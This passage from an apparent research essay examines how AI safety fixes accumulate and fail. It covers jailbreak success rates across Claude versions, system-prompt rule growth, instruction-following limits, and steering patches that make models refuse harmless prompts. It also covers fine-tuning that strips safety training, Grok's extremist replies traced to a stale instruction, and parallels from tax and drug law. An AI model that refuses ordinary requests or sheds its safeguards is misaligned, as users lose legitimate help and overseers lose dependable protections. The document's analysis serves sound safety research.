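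Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit by experiment. They let simple filters make more and more queries before choosing an answer. The rate of harmful answers fell at first and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter they tried. But they used keywords to identify harmful answers, and some of the filters also relied on keywords, so the remaining failures may reflect crude tools rather than a limit that better filters would also meet.

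### Which condition fails most often?

Repair is the step that fails most often, at least in software, where there are public counts. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave early results from a programme that uses Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source programs, 75 of which had been patched. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more patches soon. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details.

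The backlog remained in November. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared how many reports led to fixes in different programmes:

| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| syzbot, an automated tester for Linux (within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
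| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own work (within 90 days) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Big Sleep, a Google AI agent with a small number of selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |

Maintainers fixed most reports when there were few of them or when the testing was part of their normal work. The programmes also differ in the age, severity and validity of their reports, so the way a report arrives may not explain the whole gap. The syzbot figures are from 2019 to 2023, so the problem predates the recent AI tools.

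Vulnerabilities are being found faster but not fixed faster. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet at the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports from researchers to software makers, the median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. If the maker eventually gets to every report, a backlog only delays the last fix, but attacks stay open permanently when the maker never gets to the reports about them.

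The discovery condition is harder to check, because nobody can list the attacks that remain undiscovered. Old bugs give some idea of how small the chance of discovery can be. In the second half of 2026, people reported serious bugs that were at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, though outside the Linux kernel they knew the bug's age for only 2% to 3% of records. Those bugs could always have been found, but the chance was tiny until the tools improved. The theorem needs only a chance above zero, so it would have held for these bugs while leaving users exposed for a decade. With AI models, the condition can fail completely if the maker's tests leave out a whole kind of input and the attackers who know about it keep quiet.

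Retaining fixes is a particular problem for AI models, because the maker periodically replaces the whole model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of automated attack. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. Part of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be due to a newer attacking model, which Franco used only against Fable 5.1. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors, and four of the newer models broke their constraints more often.

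Neither study followed individual fixes, so we don't know how many stopped working. A maker could find out by storing every attack it has fixed and rerunning them all on each new version. Majumdar and Chavan built a small demonstration of such a check for input filters. It includes harmless requests that the filter must let through, so it cannot pass by blocking everything. As with the patched "purple" models, new variants could still succeed even after a perfect score on the stored attacks.

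## What happens to a system as its fixes and rules pile up?

If a system's maker keeps every fix, the list grows long and can itself cause failures. Rules can contradict one another, go out of date or block people who have done nothing wrong. Deleting old rules would help, but it is much harder than adding new ones.

Someone who adds a rule can point to the incident behind it, but someone who wants to delete it has to show that the incident would not happen again. If the rule guards against a one-in-a-million failure, that takes about three million test conversations without a failure. Nobody gets blamed for adding a rule, but an employee who deletes one may be blamed if the failure returns.

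The programmer Flavio Copes noticed the same habit in the instruction files he writes for coding agents. When an agent edited the wrong file or published a post too early, his instinct was to add a rule. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, he calls the result "prompt debt". Each rule made sense when he added it, but months later the agent had to read a pile of them, some repetitive and others conflicting.

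### How quickly conflicts can multiply

Any two rules can clash, so a list of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, and adding a 51st creates 50 more. A hundred rules make 4,950. A reviewer spending one minute on each pair would need about 20 hours for 50 rules and 82 hours for 100.

Most pairs of rules are unrelated, but if only one pair in 500 conflicts, a list of 50 rules contains two or three conflicts and a list of 100 contains about ten.

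Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) provides an unintended check on this arithmetic. The experiment drew random combinations from 36 writing requirements, such as using an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter, and a program discarded combinations that no text could satisfy. The program rejected about 32% of the sets of four requirements and about 98% of the sets of twelve.

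Four requirements make six pairs, and twelve make 66. If 68% of the sets of four survive, each pair has about a 94% chance of being compatible. Multiplying that chance across all 66 pairs predicts that 1.4% of the sets of twelve will survive, and about 2% did. Requirements about the form of a short text conflict far more often than, say, a rule about helplines and one about copyright. A real rulebook should therefore have a much lower rate of conflict per pair, but its number of pairs grows in the same way.

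Rules can also interfere without contradicting each other. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 discouraged bullet points without giving a reason. Breunig (2026) complained in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that the model still wrote short, bullet-like points but packed them into dense paragraphs. Anthropic relaxed the rule in the next version and explained when formatting would seem too formal.

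### The history of one chatbot's instructions

Anthropic publishes the standing instructions, or system prompts, for its Claude chat apps and keeps the old versions. The archive started in August 2024 with prompts dated that July, as Willison (2024) reported. Copes read all 29 versions available when he wrote and gave approximate word counts for several of them:

| Date | Model | Words |
|---|---|---|
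| July 2024 | Opus 3 | 350 |
| November 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | 4,112 |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | 1,706 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 3,678 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 3,350 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3,227 |

The Sonnet figure is inflated because that entry contains two similar sets of instructions, one for chats with images and one for chats without. The prompt for the Opus models grew about tenfold in under two years and then shrank slightly.

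Several passages in Anthropic's system prompts were clearly written in response to single events. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026) directs people with eating disorders to one helpline instead of another that has closed. A whole paragraph explains why Anthropic suspended two models in June. Fable 5.1's prompt received a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

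Other rules grow as exceptions are added. The list of sensitive information in Fable 5's prompt had a 14-word entry on financial details. In Fable 5.1, the entry was 62 words long. It added invoices and savings as sensitive and excluded rent, budgets and the name of a person's bank. Breunig inferred that requests involving financial details had caused enough incidents to justify a rewrite.

Anthropic does delete rules. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model might otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the note for Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). That decision was easy because anyone could check whether the reason for the note still applied. It is less clear why, for Fable 5.1, Anthropic deleted a rule against encouraging people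 to keep talking to Claude. Breunig wanted to see the data behind the deletion and wondered whether the rule had led to abrupt endings or just less use.

A rule that one model no longer needs may be useful again for a later one. Opus 4.6 had an instruction not to say "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, presumably because the new model had lost the habit, as Willison suggested. By September, Fable 5.1 had the same instruction, now with an explanation, and the November prompt for Opus 5 has it too.

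Deletions are hard to count because the archive is incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models show only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison noticed that guidelines for ending abusive conversations had disappeared from Fable 5.1's published prompt. When he asked the model about them, it described detailed rules and attributed them to an unpublished part of its instructions, so some text that appears to have been deleted may have been moved to unpublished sections.

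The facts in a prompt can go out of date faster than the rules. Between 30 October and 9 November, Anthropic updated model names and product details for Opus 5 but did not change the rules on refusals, tone and wellbeing. The November version still described a way of redirecting requests between models as "very recent", although Copes had found it in the July prompt.

Leaving an old instruction in place can do harm. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted extremist replies on X. xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had accidentally been included in the system prompt and made Grok mirror the tone of other people's posts, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. The company took Grok offline and removed the instruction. A few days later, it added new instructions because Grok had been searching for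 Musk's opinions when people asked for its own. One of them, noted by Willison (2025), told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

### From one page to a rulebook

Social media companies have been accumulating rules for longer. In the late 2000s, Facebook's moderators worked from about a page of instructions. In December 2018, Max Fisher of the New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of the company's internal rulebooks, which an employee had given the newspaper. The page counts aren't strictly comparable, since the later documents included presentation slides and guidance for particular countries.

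Facebook employees met every other Tuesday to revise the rules, yet the material still described the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić as a fugitive seven years after his arrest. Companies do sometimes make large deletions, as Facebook's parent company Meta did in January 2025 when it dropped several restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. But Meta dropped them because management had changed its mind about what people should be allowed to post, so we can learn little from the episode about how to find rules that have stopped being useful.

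### How many instructions can a model follow?

Even if no two rules conflict, a model may overlook some of them. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a test called IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them and missed about 160. The models also favoured earlier instructions, so if a maker adds each new fix at the end, the model may be more likely to miss the newest ones.

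That result was out of date within a year. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and found that current models included all 500 words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* therefore extended the test to thousands of words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began missing words at about 750, while GPT-5.5, apart from one dip, still included 99% at 5,000. Arize concluded that long, detailed prompts were now practical, but acknowledged that its results did not prove models would follow every kind of instruction in them.

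IFScale reports the average share of instructions followed, but a maker usually needs the model to follow all of them. If a model obeys each rule 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it will obey every rule 61% of the time when there are 50 rules and 13% of the time when there are 200.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned particular words, and counted only the essays that followed every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules it never did, and no other model did so more than 2% of the time. The 24% rate with 40 rules corresponds to obeying each rule about 96.5% of the time. At that reliability, about 6% of the essays with 80 rules would have been perfect, so the individual rules must also have become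 harder to follow.

Vasileva's requirements were harder, and performance collapsed with fewer of them. The average model met each of eight requirements about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If every model had met every requirement independently 41% of the time, the rate for all eight would have been 0.08%. The measured rate was higher, probably because strong models and easy requirements account for most of the successes. The rate of meeting every requirement fell below 50% at seven requirements for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, and at three or fewer for 12 of the models. Asking a model to plan first did not help. Letting it correct its answer, or giving it five attempts, raised this limit by only one or two requirements.

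Researchers disagree about why performance falls. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that conflict between instructions was an important cause. They built a tool that scores the conflict in a list of instructions, so that developers can see the effect of adding one. Vasileva found that failures were almost independent, and that those that occurred together mostly shared a feature, such as the number of sentences. But Vasileva had excluded impossible combinations of instructions, so the experiment could not measure how much direct conflicts hurt performance. A developer with a real list can expect some rules to conflict and the model to overlook some of the others.

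Older models were much worse at following many instructions at once. In tests described in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), two models from 2024 followed a limit on line length 97% and 99% of the time when it was the only instruction, but 2% and 20% of the time when they were given five others as well. *AGENTIF* (2025) reported success rates close to zero for every model once the instructions for an AI agent exceeded 6,000 words.

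All these tests are harder than ordinary use in that every rule applies to every answer, whereas a chatbot's rule about eating disorders, for example, is irrelevant to most conversations. But the tests are also easier in that nobody is trying to make the model break a rule.

### Damage to nearby harmless requests

A single patch can also do harm by changing how the system responds to requests that merely resemble the one it was meant to block. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured this for activation steering, which repairs a model without retraining it. A model processes text as long lists of internal numbers, and steering adds a pattern to those numbers that makes a refusal more likely.

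The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from public jailbreak collections and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates and unsuitable items. They ran these on eight open models and selected 50 clearly harmful answers from each, giving 400 failures that a patch should prevent.

For each failure, the researchers generated 29 similar prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Five had the same structure as the original but a harmless purpose, and five used its harmful words in a harmless way, such as in a factual question. A good patch should make the model refuse the original and its harmful variants while still answering the ten harmless prompts.

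The main tests covered four steering methods on four models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in general knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 points |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 points |

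CAST's result is the most worrying for a maker who relies on standard tests, because the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, barely moved while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3% to 29%. AlphaSteer showed that such damage wasn't inevitable. On the small model Qwen2.5-3B, it raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40.1% to 92.5%, and the model still answered 94.2% of harmless prompts, down from 98.6%. With AST, by contrast, Gemma 3 4B answered only 28.4% of harmless prompts.

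AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, while the other methods try to be more selective, which probably explains why AST usually did the most damage. The harmless prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary users would be refused. Each test also covered only the area around one failure. Canesse and colleagues say researchers still need to study how the damage adds up when a maker repairs many failures at once.

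### Later changes that undo earlier ones

Repairs made by training can also disappear when someone trains the model again. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it (briefly training it further) on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by less.

Repeated small edits can cause a similar loss. In 2024, Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli changed facts stored in a model one at a time. The model gradually lost the earlier edits, until a single edit broke it and erased nearly all of them at once. These edits concerned facts, not safety, and used methods that directly alter a few of the model's weights.

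More recent models have the same problem. Canesse and colleagues cite *GRP-Obliteration*, a 2026 paper by Mark Russinovich and colleagues, who removed the safety training of openly available models by training them further on a single prompt. Russinovich's team did this deliberately, and the method requires control over the model's training. A company that updates its own model has good reason to preserve the old fixes, so the results show that safety training can be fragile but not how often a careful developer loses it.

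### A small error rate and a very large number of users

Even when a filter rarely makes mistakes, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that catches every harmful request and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others will stop 10,000 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Someone who makes 20 harmless requests a day would have a 45% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once in a month.

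Adding filters raises the share of harmless requests that a system blocks. If twenty filters each block 0.1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 2%. If they make the same mistakes, the combined rate is lower, but the extra filters then probably add less protection as well.

Companies publish few figures on false positives. In a statement quoted in the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes correct decisions, and Anthropic does not say what share were false positives. It also dates from the launch of a model that Anthropic has since replaced twice. At a service with ten million sessions a day, a 4% trigger rate would affect 400,000 of them. Each affected user loses less than with an outright refusal, because a less capable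 model answers instead.

Arize found a different kind of false positive in its test. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists of ordinary words, and refused more often as the lists got longer, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety classifier. Arize had to remove suspicious words and retry many times before it could measure anything else. Few customers send a chatbot thousands of unrelated words, but many send long documents, which also create more chances for a false positive.

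### Keeping the list under control

Rerunning stored attacks after every change, which programmers call regression testing, can reveal earlier fixes that no longer work. The tests should also include harmless requests that closely resemble the blocked ones, as PatchBench does, to reveal over-blocking that a general exam can miss entirely.

The same tests can help a maker delete rules. If it stores the conversation that led to each rule, it can remove the rule, rerun the conversation and see whether the failure returns. Suppose the failure originally happened in one out of five attempts. If it returned at that rate, 20 attempts in a row would all succeed only about 1% of the time, so 20 clean runs would be good evidence that the rule can go. Rules against common failures, such as overusing "honestly", therefore take few runs to test, but rules against rare failures can take millions, and rare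 failures often have the worst consequences.

A maker could also give each rule an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for keeping it. This works best for temporary facts, such as the name of the current president. Copes recommends storing fast-changing facts outside the main prompt. Automatic expiry is riskier for a safety rule, because a year without incidents may mean the rule is working. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, now includes a command that looks for outdated, excessive or conflicting instructions.

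Stronger models may need fewer rules. When Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code in September 2025, its system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced that the company had removed over 80% of the prompt for its more advanced models. According to Copes, the team had found that its instructions conflicted with each other, and the cut caused no clear drop in performance on its coding tests.

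Old instructions can make a better model perform worse. Breunig describes a user whose instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable 5 until he deleted many of them. Breunig attributes this to newer models following instructions more literally. Fable 5's prompt specified how many searches to make for each type of question, while Fable 5.1's calls for as many as the answer needs. Willison reported that the Claude Code team also advises against adding examples to the prompts of recent models. Fable 5.1's prompt still has one in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the same request and also got the skateboarding axolotl.

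The 80% cut is good evidence that many instructions about how to write code had become unnecessary. It is much weaker evidence about rules against attackers. Coding tests contain ordinary tasks, so the results could stay the same even if a deleted line had been blocking an attack. Anthropic's chat prompt, which covers self-harm, weapons and people looking for loopholes, was still more than 3,000 words long the same month.

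## Do general standards work better than lists of prohibitions?

A list of prohibitions has gaps where its authors failed to foresee something, and both lawmakers and AI developers have tried to cover these gaps with general standards. Lawmakers who write a rule decide in advance what it forbids, as with a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. If they instead write a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a judge decides what is unreasonable when a case comes up. The judge can allow for fog or an empty road, but the driver has to guess what the judge will think.

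Legal history shows how general standards and lists of prohibitions perform when people try to get around them. Paid advisers have searched tax codes for loopholes for generations, and chemists have designed drugs to fall just outside the lists of banned substances. Governments have counted some of the results.

### When each one is cheaper

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create because lawmakers have to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use because people who want to obey have to work out what a court would decide, and the court then has to do the same work for each case.

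Suppose that researching and writing a rule for one kind of conduct costs £50,000, and that a standard costs nothing extra to write but adds £500 in legal advice and court time to every case. The rule pays for itself after 100 cases:

| Kind of conduct | Cases | Cost of a rule | Cost of a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10,000 | £50,000 | £5,000,000 |
| Rare | 3 | £50,000 | £1,500 |

The calculation changes when people change their behaviour to avoid the rules. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for a tax scheme, and 10,000 customers who will buy whichever design is still legal. Rules against the ten most popular designs would cost £500,000 and achieve little, because the customers would move to the eleventh. Rules against all 1,000 would cost £50 million, assuming lawmakers could think of them all. Judging all 10,000 cases under a standard would cost £5 million.

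However, Kaplow pointed out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, and rules often help with that. Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be short and very broad, and a standard can include pages of criteria. Replacing a list with a general standard therefore usually changes both timing and detail, so it can be hard to tell which made the difference.

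### Tax: 93 changes to the law, then one general rule

Tax avoidance means using the law to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. Unlike evasion, it is legal, so the authorities cannot simply prosecute the people who sell avoidance schemes. Since 2004 the UK has supported a find-and-fix approach by legally requiring these sellers, known as promoters, to disclose certain kinds of scheme to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), partly so that Parliament can close loopholes sooner.

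By spring 2012, according to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012), promoters had disclosed 2,289 tax avoidance schemes and HMRC had initiated 93 anti-avoidance changes to tax law. The government could respond quickly. On 5 March 2012 a promoter disclosed a scheme for creating artificial property losses, and eight days later the government announced a change in the law, effective that day.

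Despite this speed, promoters still disclosed between 118 and 177 new schemes in each of the last four years, many of them variations on earlier ones. The National Audit Office found no evidence that people were using such schemes less. A narrow change might stop the scheme it targeted, but promoters could bring out a variant that avoided the new conditions. The office added that such changes made tax law longer and more complex and could open new opportunities for avoidance. Software makers and AI developers also face the problem that a fix can miss variants of the failure it targets and can cause harm of its own.

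The fixes did have some effect beyond individual schemes. According to Tax Journal's *Anti-avoidance legislation figures*, changes in the law dealt with 572 disclosed schemes over six years, with the annual number falling from 223 in the year to May 2006 to 17 in the year to May 2011. If no more than 93 changes dealt with all of them, the average change covered at least six disclosed schemes, though some of the schemes were probably near copies of one another. Tax practitioners also told the auditors that the changes had reduced the opportunities for avoidance and that the large accountancy firms had become less active. Small specialist firms had taken over much of the business.

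Judges could already consider a law's purpose as well as its wording, but this did not always stop tax avoidance. In a 2011 case, Lord Justice Thomas ruled for the taxpayers but complained that they had received benefits "that Parliament cannot possibly have intended". The same year, a review for the Treasury led by the barrister Graham Aaronson concluded that specific rules, disclosure and purposive interpretation together could not deal with some of the worst schemes. Tax Journal's *Anti-abuse rule will safeguard centre ground responsible tax planning says Aaronson* reported a warning that a broad general rule could undermine responsible tax planning, and Aaronson recommended a narrow one.

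Parliament adopted a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) in 2013. Despite its name, it is a standard in Kaplow's sense. It applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose, if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) calls this the double reasonableness test. HMRC has to show that nobody could reasonably disagree with its view that a scheme is unreasonable.

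The test protects honest taxpayers from false positives but lets many doubtful arrangements through. HMRC carries the burden of proof and must ask an independent panel for its opinion before it can finally apply the rule. The rule clearly does not cover choosing to run a business as a company or putting savings into a tax-free account. It also clearly does not cover many of the arrangements by multinational companies that had caused public anger before it passed. The specific rules stay in force, and the GAAR can also catch a scheme built to exploit a defect in one of them.

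One GAAR panel opinion can cover many people because HMRC may apply it to equivalent arrangements. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions, while HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's opinions to taxpayers. At least 80% of the published opinions concerned contrived ways of paying employees and directors. The panel said in 2021 that nobody should be surprised when similar schemes led to similar conclusions.

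The panel is still applying the same test to new designs. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) concerned a scheme for avoiding inheritance tax through gifts of shares to an employee trust, and HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerned disguised pay. In both cases the panel found the arrangements unreasonable. It does not find against every arrangement, since Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions an opinion on when arrangements for repaying a company loan may not be abusive. The general wording has therefore covered schemes that nobody had described in 2013, which a list could not have done, although some people still devise new ones.

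The market has shrunk. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) estimates the annual loss from schemes sold to individuals at about £0.5 billion, down from £1.5 billion in 2005–06. HMRC knew of 20 to 30 active promoters, compared with the 50 to 100 it believed existed in 2012. The GAAR explains only part of the decline, and nobody has measured how much. Some of the decline may have come before 2013, and HMRC later gained powers to name promoters, order them to stop selling a scheme and fine them if they continued.

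Lists are also still used alongside the standard. The duty to disclose depends on a set of "hallmarks" describing the schemes it covers. When HMRC complained that promoters of disguised pay were redesigning their schemes to avoid these hallmarks, it proposed adding another one. The Finance Bill introduced in December 2025 combined the two approaches, according to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*. One clause prohibits promoting any marketed arrangement with no realistic prospect of success, and another prohibits promoting arrangements that the government lists in regulations. Once a scheme is listed, officials don't have to argue about its prospects each time.

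### Drugs: lists, analogues and a blanket ban

Drug laws traditionally name the substances they ban, sometimes with definitions that cover a chemical family. A chemist can escape such a list by altering a molecule slightly. The UK banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, and in July it banned naphyrone, which sellers had begun offering as a replacement. The EU's drugs agency counted 101 substances reported for the first time in Europe in 2014, about two a week.

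The United States had tried a standard much earlier. Its 1986 analogue law treats a substance intended for human consumption like a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of one. The substance must also have a substantially similar effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. Prosecutors can therefore act before an agency lists the new molecule. But chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity, so trials can become disputes between expert witnesses. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado found the law unconstitutionally vague as applied to one drug, after experts had disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough.

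Prosecutors must also prove that the seller knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue, as the Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). This requirement protects sellers who honestly misjudged a vague boundary, but it makes convictions harder. The government kept listing individual substances, and in 2025 Congress permanently banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule. This definition is a rule, because its content is fixed in advance, but it covers a family of variants.

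The UK went further than either approach with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it, except exempted ones such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. Under this default-deny rule, changing a molecule no longer helps a seller if the new version still affects the mind, and a court does not need to compare chemical structures. One of the Act's stated aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and lawmakers.

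The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely stopped. Police forces identified 332 retailers that had closed or stopped selling the new drugs, and most British online sellers had withdrawn before the Act came into force. Use among adults fell considerably, mainly because of a drop among people aged 16 to 24. According to the review, the Act was probably responsible for much of this, since overall drug use had not fallen. But the ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group to prove it.

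Courts had to decide whether laughing gas was psychoactive, whether it was an exempt medicine, and whether synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive. By the time of the review, they had ruled that the Act covered both substances. There had been around 270 prosecutions, and the government had not needed to amend the list of exemptions. The broad ban thus caused some early uncertainty, but there was no sign that it had damaged legitimate trade.

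Much of the remaining trade moved out of sight. Street dealers became the main source for many users, particularly of synthetic cannabinoids, and Britain remained one of the leading sources of the new drugs on the dark web. Interviews and other qualitative research suggested that some homeless and other vulnerable users had switched to traditional drugs, though nobody could say how many. Class A drug use rose in the general population, but at a different time and in different groups, so the Home Office could not say whether the Act had contributed. Use of the new drugs in prisons stayed high or increased.

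New substances also kept appearing. The review offered two explanations, both relevant to other systems that add a standard to an existing list. The older Misuse of Drugs Act still carried heavier penalties for listed drugs, so chemists gained something by staying off its list. The drugs are also sold worldwide, so a molecule that no longer avoids British law may still get around another country's. Across Europe, the number of substances reported for the first time had dropped to 51 by 2017 and was 47 in 2024. A decline that large across many countries cannot be attributed to one British law.

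The two laws sometimes interfered with each other. When the government temporarily lists a drug under the older law, the 2016 Act no longer covers it, so the Act's offence of possessing the drug in prison no longer applies. This made temporary listing less attractive for the drugs that were causing trouble in prisons. The government has nevertheless continued to move substances onto the list. It added laughing gas in 2023, after the review had found no sign that the Act had reduced use of the gas.

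Humphries (2022) was more critical in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, finding a gap between what was politically expedient and what reduced harm in practice. The Act did, however, stop sellers from escaping the ban through small chemical changes, which a list could not do. Default deny was practical here because the list of permitted things was short, as with Ranum's list of legitimate programs.

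### Training a model on reasons

To train a model on forbidden examples, a developer shows it many harmful requests, each with an approved refusal, and rewards it for giving similar answers. The model has to infer which other requests to refuse. If every example about poisons contains a refusal, the model may learn to refuse to give instructions for murder or to refuse any question that mentions poison, including one from a worried parent, because the examples fit both rules.

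Training on explained principles gives the model more information about which lesson to draw. The developer writes down what the model should do and why, and uses that text to produce or judge the training answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences become the reward for further training. The model still learns from examples, so the two approaches differ mainly in where the examples come from and whether they include the reasons.

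Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly favours cultivating good judgement over encouraging the model to follow clear rules, for two reasons. First, it compares the model to an experienced professional, whom an employer would trust to handle unexpected situations better than a rigid checklist could. Second, Anthropic thinks that training a model to follow a narrow rule can teach it something broad and unwanted about itself. For example, a model that always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this was no use to the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

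For this reason, Anthropic explains the constitution's instructions at length. It wants Claude to understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, where Claude helps write conversations to which the constitution is relevant and helps rank possible answers by how well they fit it.

Some prohibitions remain absolute. For example, Claude should never give significant help with a bioweapons attack. Other "hard constraints" cover attacks on critical infrastructure, sexual material involving children and attempts to seize illegitimate power over society. The constitution's reason for keeping them is that fixed rules are more predictable than judgement, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation. They therefore make most sense where a mistake would be catastrophic.

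This is almost the reverse of Kaplow's pattern, in which rules work better for common conduct and standards for rare conduct. The difference arises because a taxpayer who wants to apply a standard may have to pay a lawyer, whereas a language model can assess a request for a fraction of a penny while it writes the answer. The choice between rules and standards then depends much less on how common the conduct is and much more on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

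OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, first appeared in May 2024. It arranges instructions in a chain of command, so that OpenAI's rules override those of the companies that build products on its models, and the companies' rules override the user's. Many of its provisions are defaults, which a company or user may change. Nobody outside OpenAI can change the rules at the top, and in the versions published from 2025 most of these are prohibitions, on subjects such as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm. If two of these top-level rules conflict, the model should do nothing. The model should also follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, and the document illustrates many of its principles with sample conversations.

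OpenAI teaches such policies to a model through deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in December 2024. A reasoning model first receives a request with the relevant safety policy, and writes out how the policy applies before answering. A second model, also given the policy, discards the poor attempts. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the reasoning model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In a further stage, a model given the policy scores new answers, and the scores serve as the reward for training.

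Guan and colleagues argued that earlier training made models infer the policy from many labelled examples, and that giving them the text should take less data and carry over better to unfamiliar requests. OpenAI's policies are more detailed than most of Claude's constitution, and they list categories of content and the response each calls for. OpenAI's method therefore resembles teaching someone to consult a good rulebook, while Anthropic relies more on the model's character. Both approaches depend on a model that can reason about a text's purpose.

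### Do principles carry over better than examples?

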